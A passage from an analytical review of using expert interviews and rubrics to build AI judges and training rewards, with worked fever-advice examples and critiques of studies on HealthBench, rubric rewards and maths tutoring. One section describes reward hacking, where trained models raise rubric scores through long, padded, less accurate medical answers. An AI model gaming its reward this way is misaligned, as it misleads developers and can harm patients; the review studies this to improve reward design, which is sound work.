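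Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, but they measure the experts' agreement with α and the judge's with F1, a different scale that doesn't correct for chance. For state control, if one label in ten was a flag, the experts' α of 0.69 would mean that they agreed on about 94 per cent of the sources, so the judge's F1 of 0.97 doesn't show that it was much more reliable than they were. Reporting α for the judge on the same test set would have allowed a direct comparison.

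### Judges built without experts

To find out whether the expert input made a difference, Goldfarb and colleagues had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build their own judges of source quality. Each agent got a minimal description of the task and examples of questions, answers and citations. It wrote a rubric, ran its judge, and revised the judge once after looking at the results. The expert-guided judge also used Claude Code.

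| Measure | Expert-guided judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources as experts do (ρ) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detecting bad sources (κ) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers as experts do (ρ) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in points out of 100 (lower is better) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

ρ is a correlation between two rank orders, and κ is the kappa statistic used earlier for coders. The expert-guided judge scored higher on every measure, and by a wide margin on bad sources, where Claude Code alone did barely better than chance. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that experts' judgments contain tacit distinctions that a capable model can't easily work out from examples.

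The comparison doesn't support such a specific conclusion, because the expert-guided judge had several advantages. The team had corrected it repeatedly against a gold set of about 230 labelled sources, while the agents had no gold labels and only one revision. An agent with the same labels and as many revisions might have closed much of the gap without any expert interviews.

The experts had also defined a "bad" source as one that was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence, and the agents never saw this definition. An agent could reasonably trust a manufacturer's website for the price of its own product, while the experts' scheme might count the site as bad because it is commercial. Some of the difference in κ must therefore reflect how well each agent guessed the definition. Each agent also invented its own scale from 1 to 5, so the average error depends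 partly on how someone converts those scores to points out of 100. The scales can't explain the whole difference, though, because rankings are much less sensitive to scale and the expert-guided judge still ranked sources better than Codex did.

The correlation of 0.37 for whole answers is weak, even though the judge labels individual sources well. This result deserves more attention than it gets, because a developer choosing between chatbots would care most about this measure. Each answer's score is an average over its citations, so if most answers have similar averages, a few mislabelled sources could substantially change their ranking.

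The study does not separate the effect of the interviews from that of other kinds of expert input. The six source types and the flag for state control look like rules that an experienced editor could quickly write down if asked. Neutrality probably depends more on tacit judgment, but the agents did not attempt it. Goldfarb and colleagues plan ablation tests, which remove one ingredient at a time.

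They also have a commercial interest in the answer. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* names Goldfarb as one of the two founders of Forum AI, whose business is evaluating AI models. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* presents a benchmark of chatbots' news answers that relies on the company's proprietary judging technology. The figures could still be right, but this is a good reason for someone else to repeat the comparison.

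### An experiment to isolate the interviews

A fairer test would compare interviews with just asking experts for their rules, which is cheaper. Researchers could recruit 40 editors and randomly assign them to eight panels of five. Four panels would be interviewed with the critical decision method, and the other four would spend the same number of hours writing down how they judge sources. Writers unaware of the experiment's purpose would then turn each panel's material into a standard, with the same maximum length for every panel.

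The researchers would then build two judges from each standard, using the same model throughout. One would get only the standard, and the other would also get a fixed set of labelled examples and a fixed number of revisions. A ninth pair of judges would have no expert standard, to show how much the labelled examples help without one.

Other experts who have seen none of the standards have to provide the labels and the final test. They could simply say which of two answers has the better sources. If they used one panel's categories, that panel's judge would have the same advantage Forum AI's judge had.

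The researchers should compare panels as well as individual answers, because one unusually thoughtful editor could make a panel look good. With four panels on each side, all four interview panels would beat all four others by chance only once in 70 experiments. The same design could test the fever criteria with nurses, by counting how many answers with a deliberately planted danger each judge catches and how many safe answers it wrongly fails.

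## Using the elicited standards as a training reward

A developer can use an automated judge of fever advice to compare finished chatbots or to train one, with the judge's scores as the reward that training tries to increase. Errors in the standard do more damage in training, because the chatbot gradually learns to produce whatever the judge overvalues. No published study has trained a model on rewards derived from critical decision interviews. The nearest evidence comes from a study in which experts explained their grades and from experiments with rubrics written by physicians or language models.

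### Opposite rewards from ratings and criteria

The parent of the ten-week-old could receive either of two answers. Answer A is a tidier version of the chatbot's kind reply. It opens by calmly telling the parent to keep offering feeds and watch the baby for a day. Answer B is brief and clumsy. It says that an infant with pyrexia needs in-person assessment within two hours, asks whether the infant is rousable and feeding, and suggests sponging with lukewarm water. Suppose 70 per cent of lay raters prefer A.

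Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For this probability to be 0.7, A's reward has to exceed B's by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. Training on this reward would make the dangerous answer more common.

The raters may want what the nurse wants, a healthy baby, but believe that waiting is safe. A reward model is trained only on their choice. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 people that changed what participants understood about how a simple navigation task worked. Their feedback changed accordingly, whether they compared two routes, corrected a route or used an off-switch. Standard reward-learning methods can therefore treat a false belief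 as a preference.

Now score the same answers on the four fever criteria, with invented weights of 5, 2, 1 and 1. The usual formula divides the points an answer earns by the points available:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Feeding and alertness | 2 | 0 | 2 |
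| Comfort advice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | 9 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

A gets its point for tone because it opens with a calm, plain instruction, even though the instruction is wrong. B loses the last two points for its jargon and its outdated advice about sponging.

Most recent experiments with rubric rewards use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same message, and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

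advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If seven of eight answers resemble A and one resembles B, the answer like B has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. Training then makes B's wording much more likely and A's a little less likely. The lay raters' reward would reverse the signs.

The referral criterion needs its conditions to work. Suppose someone shortens it to "tells the parent to get the child examined within two hours", and the next message is about a two-year-old who has a temperature of 38.2 °C and is playing happily. An answer like B would again score 0.78, while a good answer about home care could score at most 4/9, or 0.44, because it doesn't refer the child. The chatbot would learn to send every feverish child for urgent assessment.

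With the age limit restored, the referral criterion no longer applies to the two-year-old, so the home-care answer can earn full marks. An answer that recommends a needless urgent referral can also earn full marks, unless another criterion penalises it.

### Four ways to use the nurse's account

A weighted rubric is only one way to turn the nurse's account into a reward. The table compares it with three others.

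| Use of the account | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted rubric | The criteria, their conditions and their rough importance | Anything nobody wrote down, and the rule that some failures outweigh everything else |
| Cues as input features of a learned reward model | The details worth looking at | The nurse's own weights, because ratings determine them |
| Reasons as training examples for a judge that explains its scores | The nurse's words, attached to a particular case | Control over what the judge learns from them |
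| A decision procedure that sorts cases before scoring | The order of the nurse's questions, and the exceptions | Differences between answers that fail at the same step |

If the cues become input features, the developer still fits the reward to people's choices, so the nurse doesn't have to give percentages, which people find hard to do. One feature might record whether the answer refers the baby urgently, and another whether the baby is under three months old with a fever. The model also needs a term for their combination, or it will give referral the same weight for every child. If the choices come from people who misunderstand the cues, such as the lay raters in the example, referral for a young baby could get a negative weight even when the developer has listed the right cues.

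Training a judge on the nurse's reasons preserves more detail. The judge could learn from a comment like "she meant it as good news, but he'd had a temperature that morning", and might apply it sensibly to a baby whose temperature is 37.9 °C. It could also learn to write nurse-like explanations for scores it reaches another way. A developer can check for this as they would with a person, by changing the baby's age and seeing whether the score changes.

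In a decision procedure, the program first classifies the case. For a baby in the urgent group, an answer without a referral fails immediately, however good its comfort advice. This comes closest to how the nurse described the decision, but it can produce no training signal. If the chatbot refers such babies only 10 per cent of the time, the chance that eight independent answers all succeed or all fail is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Every answer in such a group has the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The developer could instead score failing answers on the remaining criteria, capped at 0.3, so that their rewards can still differ.

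### Rewards based on experts' explanations

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using elicited reasons as a reward. A team at the investment company Vanguard trained a small language model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained why some worked better than others. The team condensed these explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the meaning of the question (0.35), keeping names and other key terms (0.25), adding specific detail (0.25) and writing a clean query (0.15). Before training, they checked a judge based on these criteria against experts' grades. They then combined its score with an objective measure of whether the search had found the answer.

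| Training reward | Searches with the answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| No rewriting at all | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss only | 68.0% |
| Detailed search measure | 71.9% |
| Detailed search measure plus expert rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

The range in the last row covers three weightings of the rubric against the search measure, and the weighting made little difference. Two other language models, which had no access to the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher, so the gain was not limited to scores from the judge used in training.

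Bansal and colleagues emphasise a six-point improvement over the hit-or-miss reward, but that reward left the model worse than no rewriting. The gain over no rewriting was only about two points. They justified using experts by arguing that finance requires specialist judgment, yet tested the system on a public collection of general questions. They also didn't train with a rubric written without the experts' explanations. A search engineer might have quickly suggested "Keep the names in the question", so the result supports adding a sensible rubric more than it supports eliciting tacit knowledge.

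*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes an earlier system that used conversation to work out what people's judgments depended on. It showed people examples of an agent's behaviour and asked whether it was, for instance, respectful, and why. A language model then guessed which features the person was using and suggested others to consider. The system put the person's explanations into a reward model and asked about further cases where that model's predictions were uncertain.

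In two studies with 30 participants, these reward models captured people's individual definitions more accurately than the comparison systems. The participants were defining their own values, though, so no outcome could prove them wrong, whereas a patient's outcome can prove a nurse wrong. Suggesting features to experts could also give them ideas they didn't already have. For an interview project, the most useful part to borrow is the practice of returning to uncertain cases.

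### Rubrics written by physicians and by models

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that did most to establish rubric rewards, also compared expert-written rubrics with model-written ones. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical dialogues from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. Some runs used rubrics written by HealthBench's physicians, while others used rubrics that a language model wrote with or without a reference answer.

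| Training method | Score on the held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten, using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. The physicians' rubrics did better than those a model wrote unaided, but not better than those it wrote with a reference answer. This is a poor result for anyone hoping that expert-written criteria would be clearly better, especially since HealthBench's physicians also wrote the criteria for the test, so their rubrics matched it most closely. However, a reference answer already contains some expertise, and a model may be able to extract the criteria from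 it without an expert listing them.

The average score could also hide what experts add. If a model-written rubric left out the age limit for fever, the average across 1,000 dialogues would barely fall if only a few concerned young babies. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared the criteria themselves and found that models asked simply to write a rubric captured some of the general intent of physicians' rubrics but did not reproduce their fine-grained clinical criteria. The two results are compatible if most of the missing details seldom affect the total.

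Interviews might also help with writing "pitfall" criteria, which describe errors to avoid. In another test, Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from the model-written rubrics, and the trained model's score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for models to write because this requires anticipating the most common or most serious mistakes. The interview question about what a newly qualified nurse would have done is meant to collect these mistakes. A pitfall based on the clinic case would be "treats a normal temperature after medicine as a reason to stay at home".

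Older models wrote these rubrics, and current ones may write better pitfalls. An interview project should therefore compare its criteria with those the best available model writes when given the official guidance and a good reference answer.

### HealthBench and what experts can state without an interview

HealthBench shows how much physicians can put into criteria when shown a dialogue and simply asked how to score the answer. Each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points. Most apply to a single dialogue, but OpenAI also has 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many.

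Two of the consensus criteria apply to a conversation that consists of the message "My baby has a fever." Under the first, the reply should convey enough urgency without alarm, and any referral should not be "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". Under the second, the chatbot should either ask for the missing facts or explain what to do in each likely situation. Together they cover much of the fever project's criteria for tone and alertness, and they were produced without a two-hour interview. To be worth the time, the interview would need to produce less obvious points, such as that a parent may present a warning sign as good news.

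HealthBench is still in use. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* names it and a newer version, HealthBench Professional, as measures of ChatGPT's progress. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. In September 2026, OpenAI added a separate mental health benchmark that it developed with more than 80 licensed specialists (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

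Scores on the consensus criteria were already high in 2025, when seven models that OpenAI tested got between 83 and 93 per cent. The scores also depend heavily on the automated judge. In a later experiment, three judges gave the same small model's answers 78, 54 and 34 per cent on these criteria. A developer can use the scores to compare answers that the same judge has scored, but a single percentage does not reliably measure how safe a chatbot is.

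### How training exploits what a rubric leaves out

A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing better at what the reward is meant to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen because the judge misapplies the rubric or the rubric is incomplete.

To study misapplied rubrics, they trained models with a weak or a strong judge and had three more capable models check the scores. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

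Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something as stated when it was only implied, or accepted a related point as the required one. For example, if a criterion for fever advice requires asking how the baby is feeding and whether the baby wakes easily, a judge might pass an answer that asks only about feeding. Splitting that criterion in two would make this mistake harder to make.

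A strong judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After training with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

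A likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the criteria about what to include to meeting 42.5 per cent, but they met slightly fewer of those about what to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary this balance, so they can't be sure it caused the decline. Physicians' rubrics are similarly imbalanced, though, with 76.1 per cent of HealthBench's weight on things to include.

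Adding up points makes the problem worse. A longer fever rubric might give five points for urgent referral and one point each for 25 other pieces of useful information. An answer that includes 20 of these but never mentions referral scores 20/30, or 0.67. A short answer that refers the baby and includes three of them scores 8/30, or 0.27. Whoever wrote the rubric may have thought five points would make referral the priority, but the first answer's 20 smaller points easily outweigh them.

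*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening in small models trained on medical rubrics. It measured how well their answers did on HealthBench criteria specific to each dialogue and on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were kept out of training. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model trained on summed rubric points wrote 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria.

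They then kept the criteria the same but changed how the judge combined them. In one version, the judge gave credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer met all of them. In another, it read the whole list and gave a single score. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one description and adds a "failure clause" that cancels the group's points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

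| 4-billion-parameter model | Dialogue-specific criteria | Consensus criteria | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Points added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Criteria grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

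The experiment is good evidence that adding up points is a bad way to combine medical criteria. Every change to how the judge combined the criteria helped, whereas shortening the answers barely did. But all the trained versions in the table scored far below the untrained model on the consensus criteria. ProRubric reduces the number of parts whose points can offset one another, but it still adds those parts together, so extra material continues to earn points.

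Fine-tuning the same model to imitate example answers worked better. It raised the consensus score to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on the dialogue-specific criteria, but the model became worse at medical exam questions. A project with enough good answers might begin by training on them and use the rubric only to check the results. However, Gunjal and colleagues found imitation the weakest method in their comparison, so how well it works probably depends on the example answers and on what the test measures.

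In both studies of reward hacking, language models judged the answers and wrote most of the rubrics. Clinicians might have found some of the longer answers more useful than the judges did. The trained models were small, although Mahmoud and colleagues saw the weak judge's errors grow in the same way with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Testing and repairing the reward

Developers can look for some of these weaknesses before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the additive reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points. With the four fever criteria, deleting the referral from B lowers the reward from 0.78 to 0.22, so that rubric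 passes the test. The same edit would reveal the weakness of the 26-item version.

For the vital criteria, a minimum standard is safer than a large weight. Ding (2026) tried this in *ADARUBRIC* with agents that carry out tasks on websites. An agent can average 3.8 out of 5 while scoring only 1 for reasoning, so Ding trained only on attempts that reached a minimum on every part of the rubric. The trained agent completed 27.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 25.2 per cent without the filter. The Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of its 30 criteria. This rule would not protect the baby, because an answer could meet any ten and still leave out the referral.

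Several groups have automated the repairs. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes weak criteria before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains against the same list twice. These methods could make a known requirement harder to evade, but dropping criteria at random cannot add a requirement that nobody wrote down.

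Rewriting criteria without new expert judgments may not make an automated judge agree more with humans. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer wording made automated judges agree more with one another but not with humans.

Experts therefore have to review the answers as training proceeds. They should not have helped write the rubric and should not see its scores, or they may just apply it themselves. The reviews also need to start early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examined copies of the model saved during training and found that most of the drop on the consensus criteria had happened within the first 50 of 300 steps. A nurse could review 40 answers every 25 steps, half chosen at random and half from those with the highest rewards. The random half shows how the model is doing overall, and the other half is where reward hacking is most likely to appear.

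High-scoring answers that the nurse rejects are good material for another interview. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Someone needs to examine your baby within two hours, unless she settles after a feed." A judge could easily pass this answer because it contains the required advice. The nurse rejects it, and the interviewer asks at which word it went wrong and whether any other exception would be acceptable. The nurse explains that a sick baby may settle because it is too tired to cry, and says that "unless you are already at the hospital" would be fine. The team can then add a failure clause for answers that let a parent wait because the baby seems better.

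There is some evidence that adding a missing criterion helps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested an extra criterion under which the judge checked whether an answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. This raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 34.2 with added-up points, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. But the new criterion covered nearly the same things as the consensus criteria, so the result reflects a case where the developer already knows what is missing.

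Repeated revision can also correct a standard that favours the wrong kind of answer. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a language model's first rubrics for scientific writing scored AI-written text 4.2 points above experts' text. The researchers repeatedly showed the model its failures and had it revise the rubrics, until the rubrics favoured the experts by 2.76 points on papers the model hadn't used for the revisions. The researchers noticed that some criteria penalised experts for details they had deliberately left out. An expert's decision about what to omit can be tacit too, and a rubric that lists only things to include will penalise the omission.

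Sometimes the nurse will reject an answer and be unable to explain why, even in a second interview. The developer can still use the verdict by mixing ratings into the reward:

reward = (1 − *w*) × rubric reward + *w* × rating reward

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which mixing rubric rewards with automatically checkable ones worked better than using either alone, but it did not test mixing in expert ratings. It also matters whose ratings the developer uses. In the fever example, B scores 0.56 higher on the rubric and A scores 0.85 higher on the lay raters' reward, so A, the dangerous answer, wins again if *w* is more than about 0.4. If 90 per cent of nurses preferred B, their ratings would put B ahead by 2.20, and B would win at any value of *w*.

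## Comparisons with expert ratings, stated criteria and examples

A developer with a few hours of a nurse's time could use them for interviews, ratings, written rules or example answers. No published experiment has compared all four. The closest evidence comes from maths tutoring, where one team built a decision framework from interviews with teachers and another team later tested it against guidance written by a language model.

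### The Bridge framework

Online tutoring companies often hire beginners, who tend to respond to a child's mistake with "good try" or just give the answer. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used CTA, in a method called Bridge, to find out what experienced teachers do instead. Two teachers rewrote beginners' replies from real chat sessions, about 20 at a time. A researcher met with them regularly over several months to ask what they had noticed in each session, how they wanted to respond and why. Two more teachers then checked the resulting framework on new conversations. Because the teachers were commenting on other people's sessions, the interviews were closer to simulation interviews than to critical decision interviews about a remembered case.

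The framework has three steps. The teacher first infers the type of error from seven options, which include a guess, a misread question, a careless slip and a good idea that isn't quite right. The teacher then picks one of 11 strategies, such as asking a question, giving a hint or simplifying the problem. Finally, the teacher identifies the purpose of the strategy, because a teacher might ask the same question to hint at a mistake or to find out what caused it.

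Teachers applied these steps to 700 real conversations with children in first to fifth grade. Each record contains the messages before the mistake, the beginner's reply, the teacher's three decisions and the teacher's own reply. In one conversation, the tutor asked for 15 − 6 and the child wrote "it is 11?", with a question mark that suggests a guess. The beginner replied, "That was a good effort." The teacher counted down six numbers from 15 with the child to reach 9.

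### What the preference figures measure

Wang and colleagues then had three language models reply to conversations from the collection under four conditions. The models used no decisions, the teacher's decisions for that conversation, decisions they had picked themselves from the same lists, or decisions picked at random. Other teachers, recruited online, compared each reply with the beginner's original without knowing where either came from. They rated their preference from −2 (strongly for the beginner's reply) to +2 (strongly for the new one). Three teachers scored each reply, and there were 40 replies for each model in each condition.

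| Decisions supplied | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| The teacher's | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| The model's own | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The teachers' own replies scored 1.26.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4's replies were 76 per cent "more preferred" with the teacher's decisions and 88 per cent with its own. It would be easy to take this as the share of raters who chose the improved reply, but nobody compared two GPT-4 replies with each other. The figures are increases in the average score:

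(0.95 − 0.54) ÷ 0.54 = 0.76

This kind of percentage depends heavily on the starting score, and the same increase of 0.41 from 0.10 would have been 410 per cent. It is more informative to say that the teacher's decisions closed 57 per cent of the gap between GPT-4's unaided replies and the teachers' own. The reported harm from random decisions is 97 per cent in the abstract but 67 per cent in the introduction. The scores in the table support the lower figure.

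The improvement is still substantial, and the random decisions show that it doesn't come from merely mentioning an error type and a strategy in the prompt. But a teacher had read each conversation and diagnosed the mistake before the model replied. In the case of the feverish baby, a nurse would have to read the parent's message, decide that the case was urgent and then ask the chatbot to write the reply. The reply would probably improve, but the nurse would have to do the same for every parent who wrote in.

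The models' own decisions are a better test of whether the framework can work without a teacher present. Using the framework this way helped GPT-4 and Llama-2 a great deal but made GPT-3.5 worse. The interviews may not have caused the gains, because the models had to consider the child's error before replying, and that could have helped with any sensible list of errors and strategies. GPT-4 might have done just as well with a list it had written itself, but the experiment did not test this.

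### The Tutor CoPilot trial

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether children learn more, which teachers' ratings can't show. It reports a randomised trial of a tool that uses Bridge to suggest replies to tutors during live sessions. A tutor who clicks a button gets three suggestions, each based on a strategy, and can edit them or ask for a different strategy. The trial compared 388 tutors who had the tool with 395 who did not, over about seven weeks and 4,136 sessions with 1,013 students.

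Students passed the short test at the end of the lesson in 66 per cent of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62 per cent of sessions with tutors who did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about one to seven percentage points. The gain was largest for tutors with low ratings before the trial, whose students' pass rate was 65 per cent with the tool and 56 per cent without it. Tutors with the tool also asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise.

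The trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year maths scores, the outcome the researchers had originally planned to measure. But the trial was short and students moved between tutors with and without the tool, so it was poorly suited to detecting such an improvement. The lesson tests are still better evidence than a rating of how a reply looks, because they measure whether a student could do the maths.

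However, the trial is weak evidence about CTA. The comparison tutors had no AI suggestions, so the gain could have come from quick, well-worded help from any capable model. In interviews afterwards, tutors praised the tool's clear explanations of difficult topics, which a model could probably have provided without the teachers' framework. The researchers say they measured the effect of offering the tool, not of particular strategies. A third group of tutors with the same button but suggestions from an ordinary prompt would have helped to separate the effect of the framework from that of AI help in general.

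### Guidance inferred from teachers' replies

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared the Bridge framework with guidance from a language model. They prompted GPT-4o to extract the steps in the teachers' thinking from 320 of the Bridge conversations, each with the beginner's reply and the teacher's. Like the programs that infer criteria from people's choices, GPT-4o worked from what the experts did rather than their explanations of it.

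GPT-4o then used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new conversations and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one kind of guidance, or none, and wrote their own replies. Cho and colleagues measured how far these replies scored below the teachers' replies to the same mistakes.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Beginners' gap to teachers |
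|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| CTA framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Inferred from teachers' replies, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Inferred from teachers' replies, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The best guidance beat the CTA framework by 0.246 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies. When beginners wrote them, it narrowed their gap to the teachers by 0.517 points more than the framework did, leaving beginners with slightly higher scores than the teachers. Both differences were statistically significant. The CTA framework also clearly helped GPT-4o, by 0.470 points, but its benefit to beginners was less certain and did not reach the usual threshold for significance in a separate regression analysis.

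Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the CTA framework in both experiments, although no teacher had contributed to it directly. This suggests that much of what the framework contributed was already available to the model. The Bridge study did not include a similar condition.

### What the tutoring scores reward

Most of the winning guidance's advantage over the CTA framework came from tone. With GPT-4o writing, it led by 0.448 points on caring, 0.119 on sounding human and 0.170 on usefulness, though the usefulness difference was not quite significant. Among beginners, it led by 0.818 points on caring, with no significant difference on usefulness. The winning guidance has eight steps, which include acknowledging the student's effort at the start and ending with encouragement. In the CTA framework, encouragement is one option in a long list. A beginner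 can follow an instruction to open with "good try" without understanding the student's mistake.

To their credit, Cho and colleagues ran a further comparison that makes their own result less impressive. They gave GPT-4o general tutoring tips from two university web pages, and its replies scored about as well overall as those based on the best guidance. They also tried advice for tutors who help people write in English as a second language. One page of this advice raised GPT-4o's score by about 0.45 points over no guidance (calculated by subtracting the reported differences), almost as much as the CTA framework did. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of expertise in teaching maths, because advice about a different subject can improve it this much.

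Usefulness is the better measure, and the CTA framework does better on it than the overall scores suggest. The best guidance scored 0.404 and 0.603 points higher than the two pages of general tips, but only 0.170 points higher than the CTA framework. The framework therefore led the tips by roughly 0.23 and 0.43 points, although Cho and colleagues did not test these differences. The teachers' interviews may have captured something about teaching maths that general tips lack.

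The definition of usefulness had also changed since the Bridge study. Cho and colleagues added a sentence that favours replies that lead students to correct themselves over replies that give the answer. This is a reasonable view of good teaching, but the teachers wrote their replies before this standard existed. The teacher who counted down from 15 to 9 would probably lose points for giving the answer away. The CTA framework also lists correcting the mistake as a legitimate purpose, while the winning guidance is to ask probing questions.

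Both experiments relied on a model's scores, which Cho and colleagues checked against the ratings of eight people with tutoring experience. Across 40 replies, the model's scores agreed with the raters' more closely on caring (rank correlation 0.79) than on usefulness (0.54), so its scores for caring are more trustworthy. The 40 replies came from beginners, teachers and GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show that the model can reliably detect a difference of 0.17 points between two sets of GPT-4o's replies.

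GPT-4o also gave the teachers' replies and its own unguided replies average scores only about 0.04 points apart. In the Bridge study, human teachers had rated the teachers' replies far above GPT-4's. GPT-4o's replies may have become as good as the teachers', but the new scoring may also have missed some of what made the teachers' replies good.

The advantage over the CTA framework remained when Grok rescored the replies and when two newer Claude models carried out every stage. But with the two newer models, guidance inferred from teachers' replies was no longer significantly better than guidance written without those replies. A much weaker Claude model did better with the CTA framework than with any of the guidance it had written. Interviews may therefore be less useful for general advice that a capable model can already produce than for details it doesn't know, such as the clinic nurse's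 observation that a parent may describe a warning sign as good news.

The title's claim that models explain experts better than experts do goes beyond the evidence. Cho and colleagues tested whether guidance raised the scores of replies, not whether it described how the teachers had made their decisions. A good explanation should also predict how a teacher will respond to a new mistake. A researcher could test this by giving people either the CTA framework or the inferred guidance and comparing how accurately they predict which strategy a teacher would choose.

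The CTA side of the comparison was also a single framework drawn from four teachers. Cho and colleagues supplied it as three headings followed by lists of options, with no explanation of which strategy suits which error, whereas the winning guidance included an explanation of every step. A critical decision interview is meant to recover this missing information. The results are good evidence against reducing interviews to lists of options, but much weaker evidence against interviews in general.

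### Stated criteria and scored examples

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' descriptions of their own standards help a model imitate their scores. Nine experts, three in language technology research and six in the IT industry, had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers later sent them a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for the scores they gave some examples.

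The researchers put this information into a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, by model editing, which changes selected weights to insert a piece of information, usually a fact, while leaving most of the model's other knowledge alone. When edited with only an expert's background, the model gave the same score as the expert 29 per cent of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Adding the experts' reasons as well left accuracy 5.1 points lower on average than with background alone.

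The largest drop from adding criteria was 13.3 points, but some other drops were so small that they probably involved only one or two predictions. If the criteria made no difference, the eight changes would still be at least this lopsided about 7 per cent of the time. The result is a reason not to assume that more explanation always helps, but it isn't strong evidence that stated criteria do harm.

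It is also weak evidence about CTA, because a questionnaire about general criteria leaves out what makes a critical decision interview useful, such as taking experts back through a difficult case and asking what a beginner would have missed. The experts also answered after they had finished scoring, so they may have described standards they had not used, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores were the same. Even a perfect description of an expert's current standard would therefore not have matched many of the original scores.

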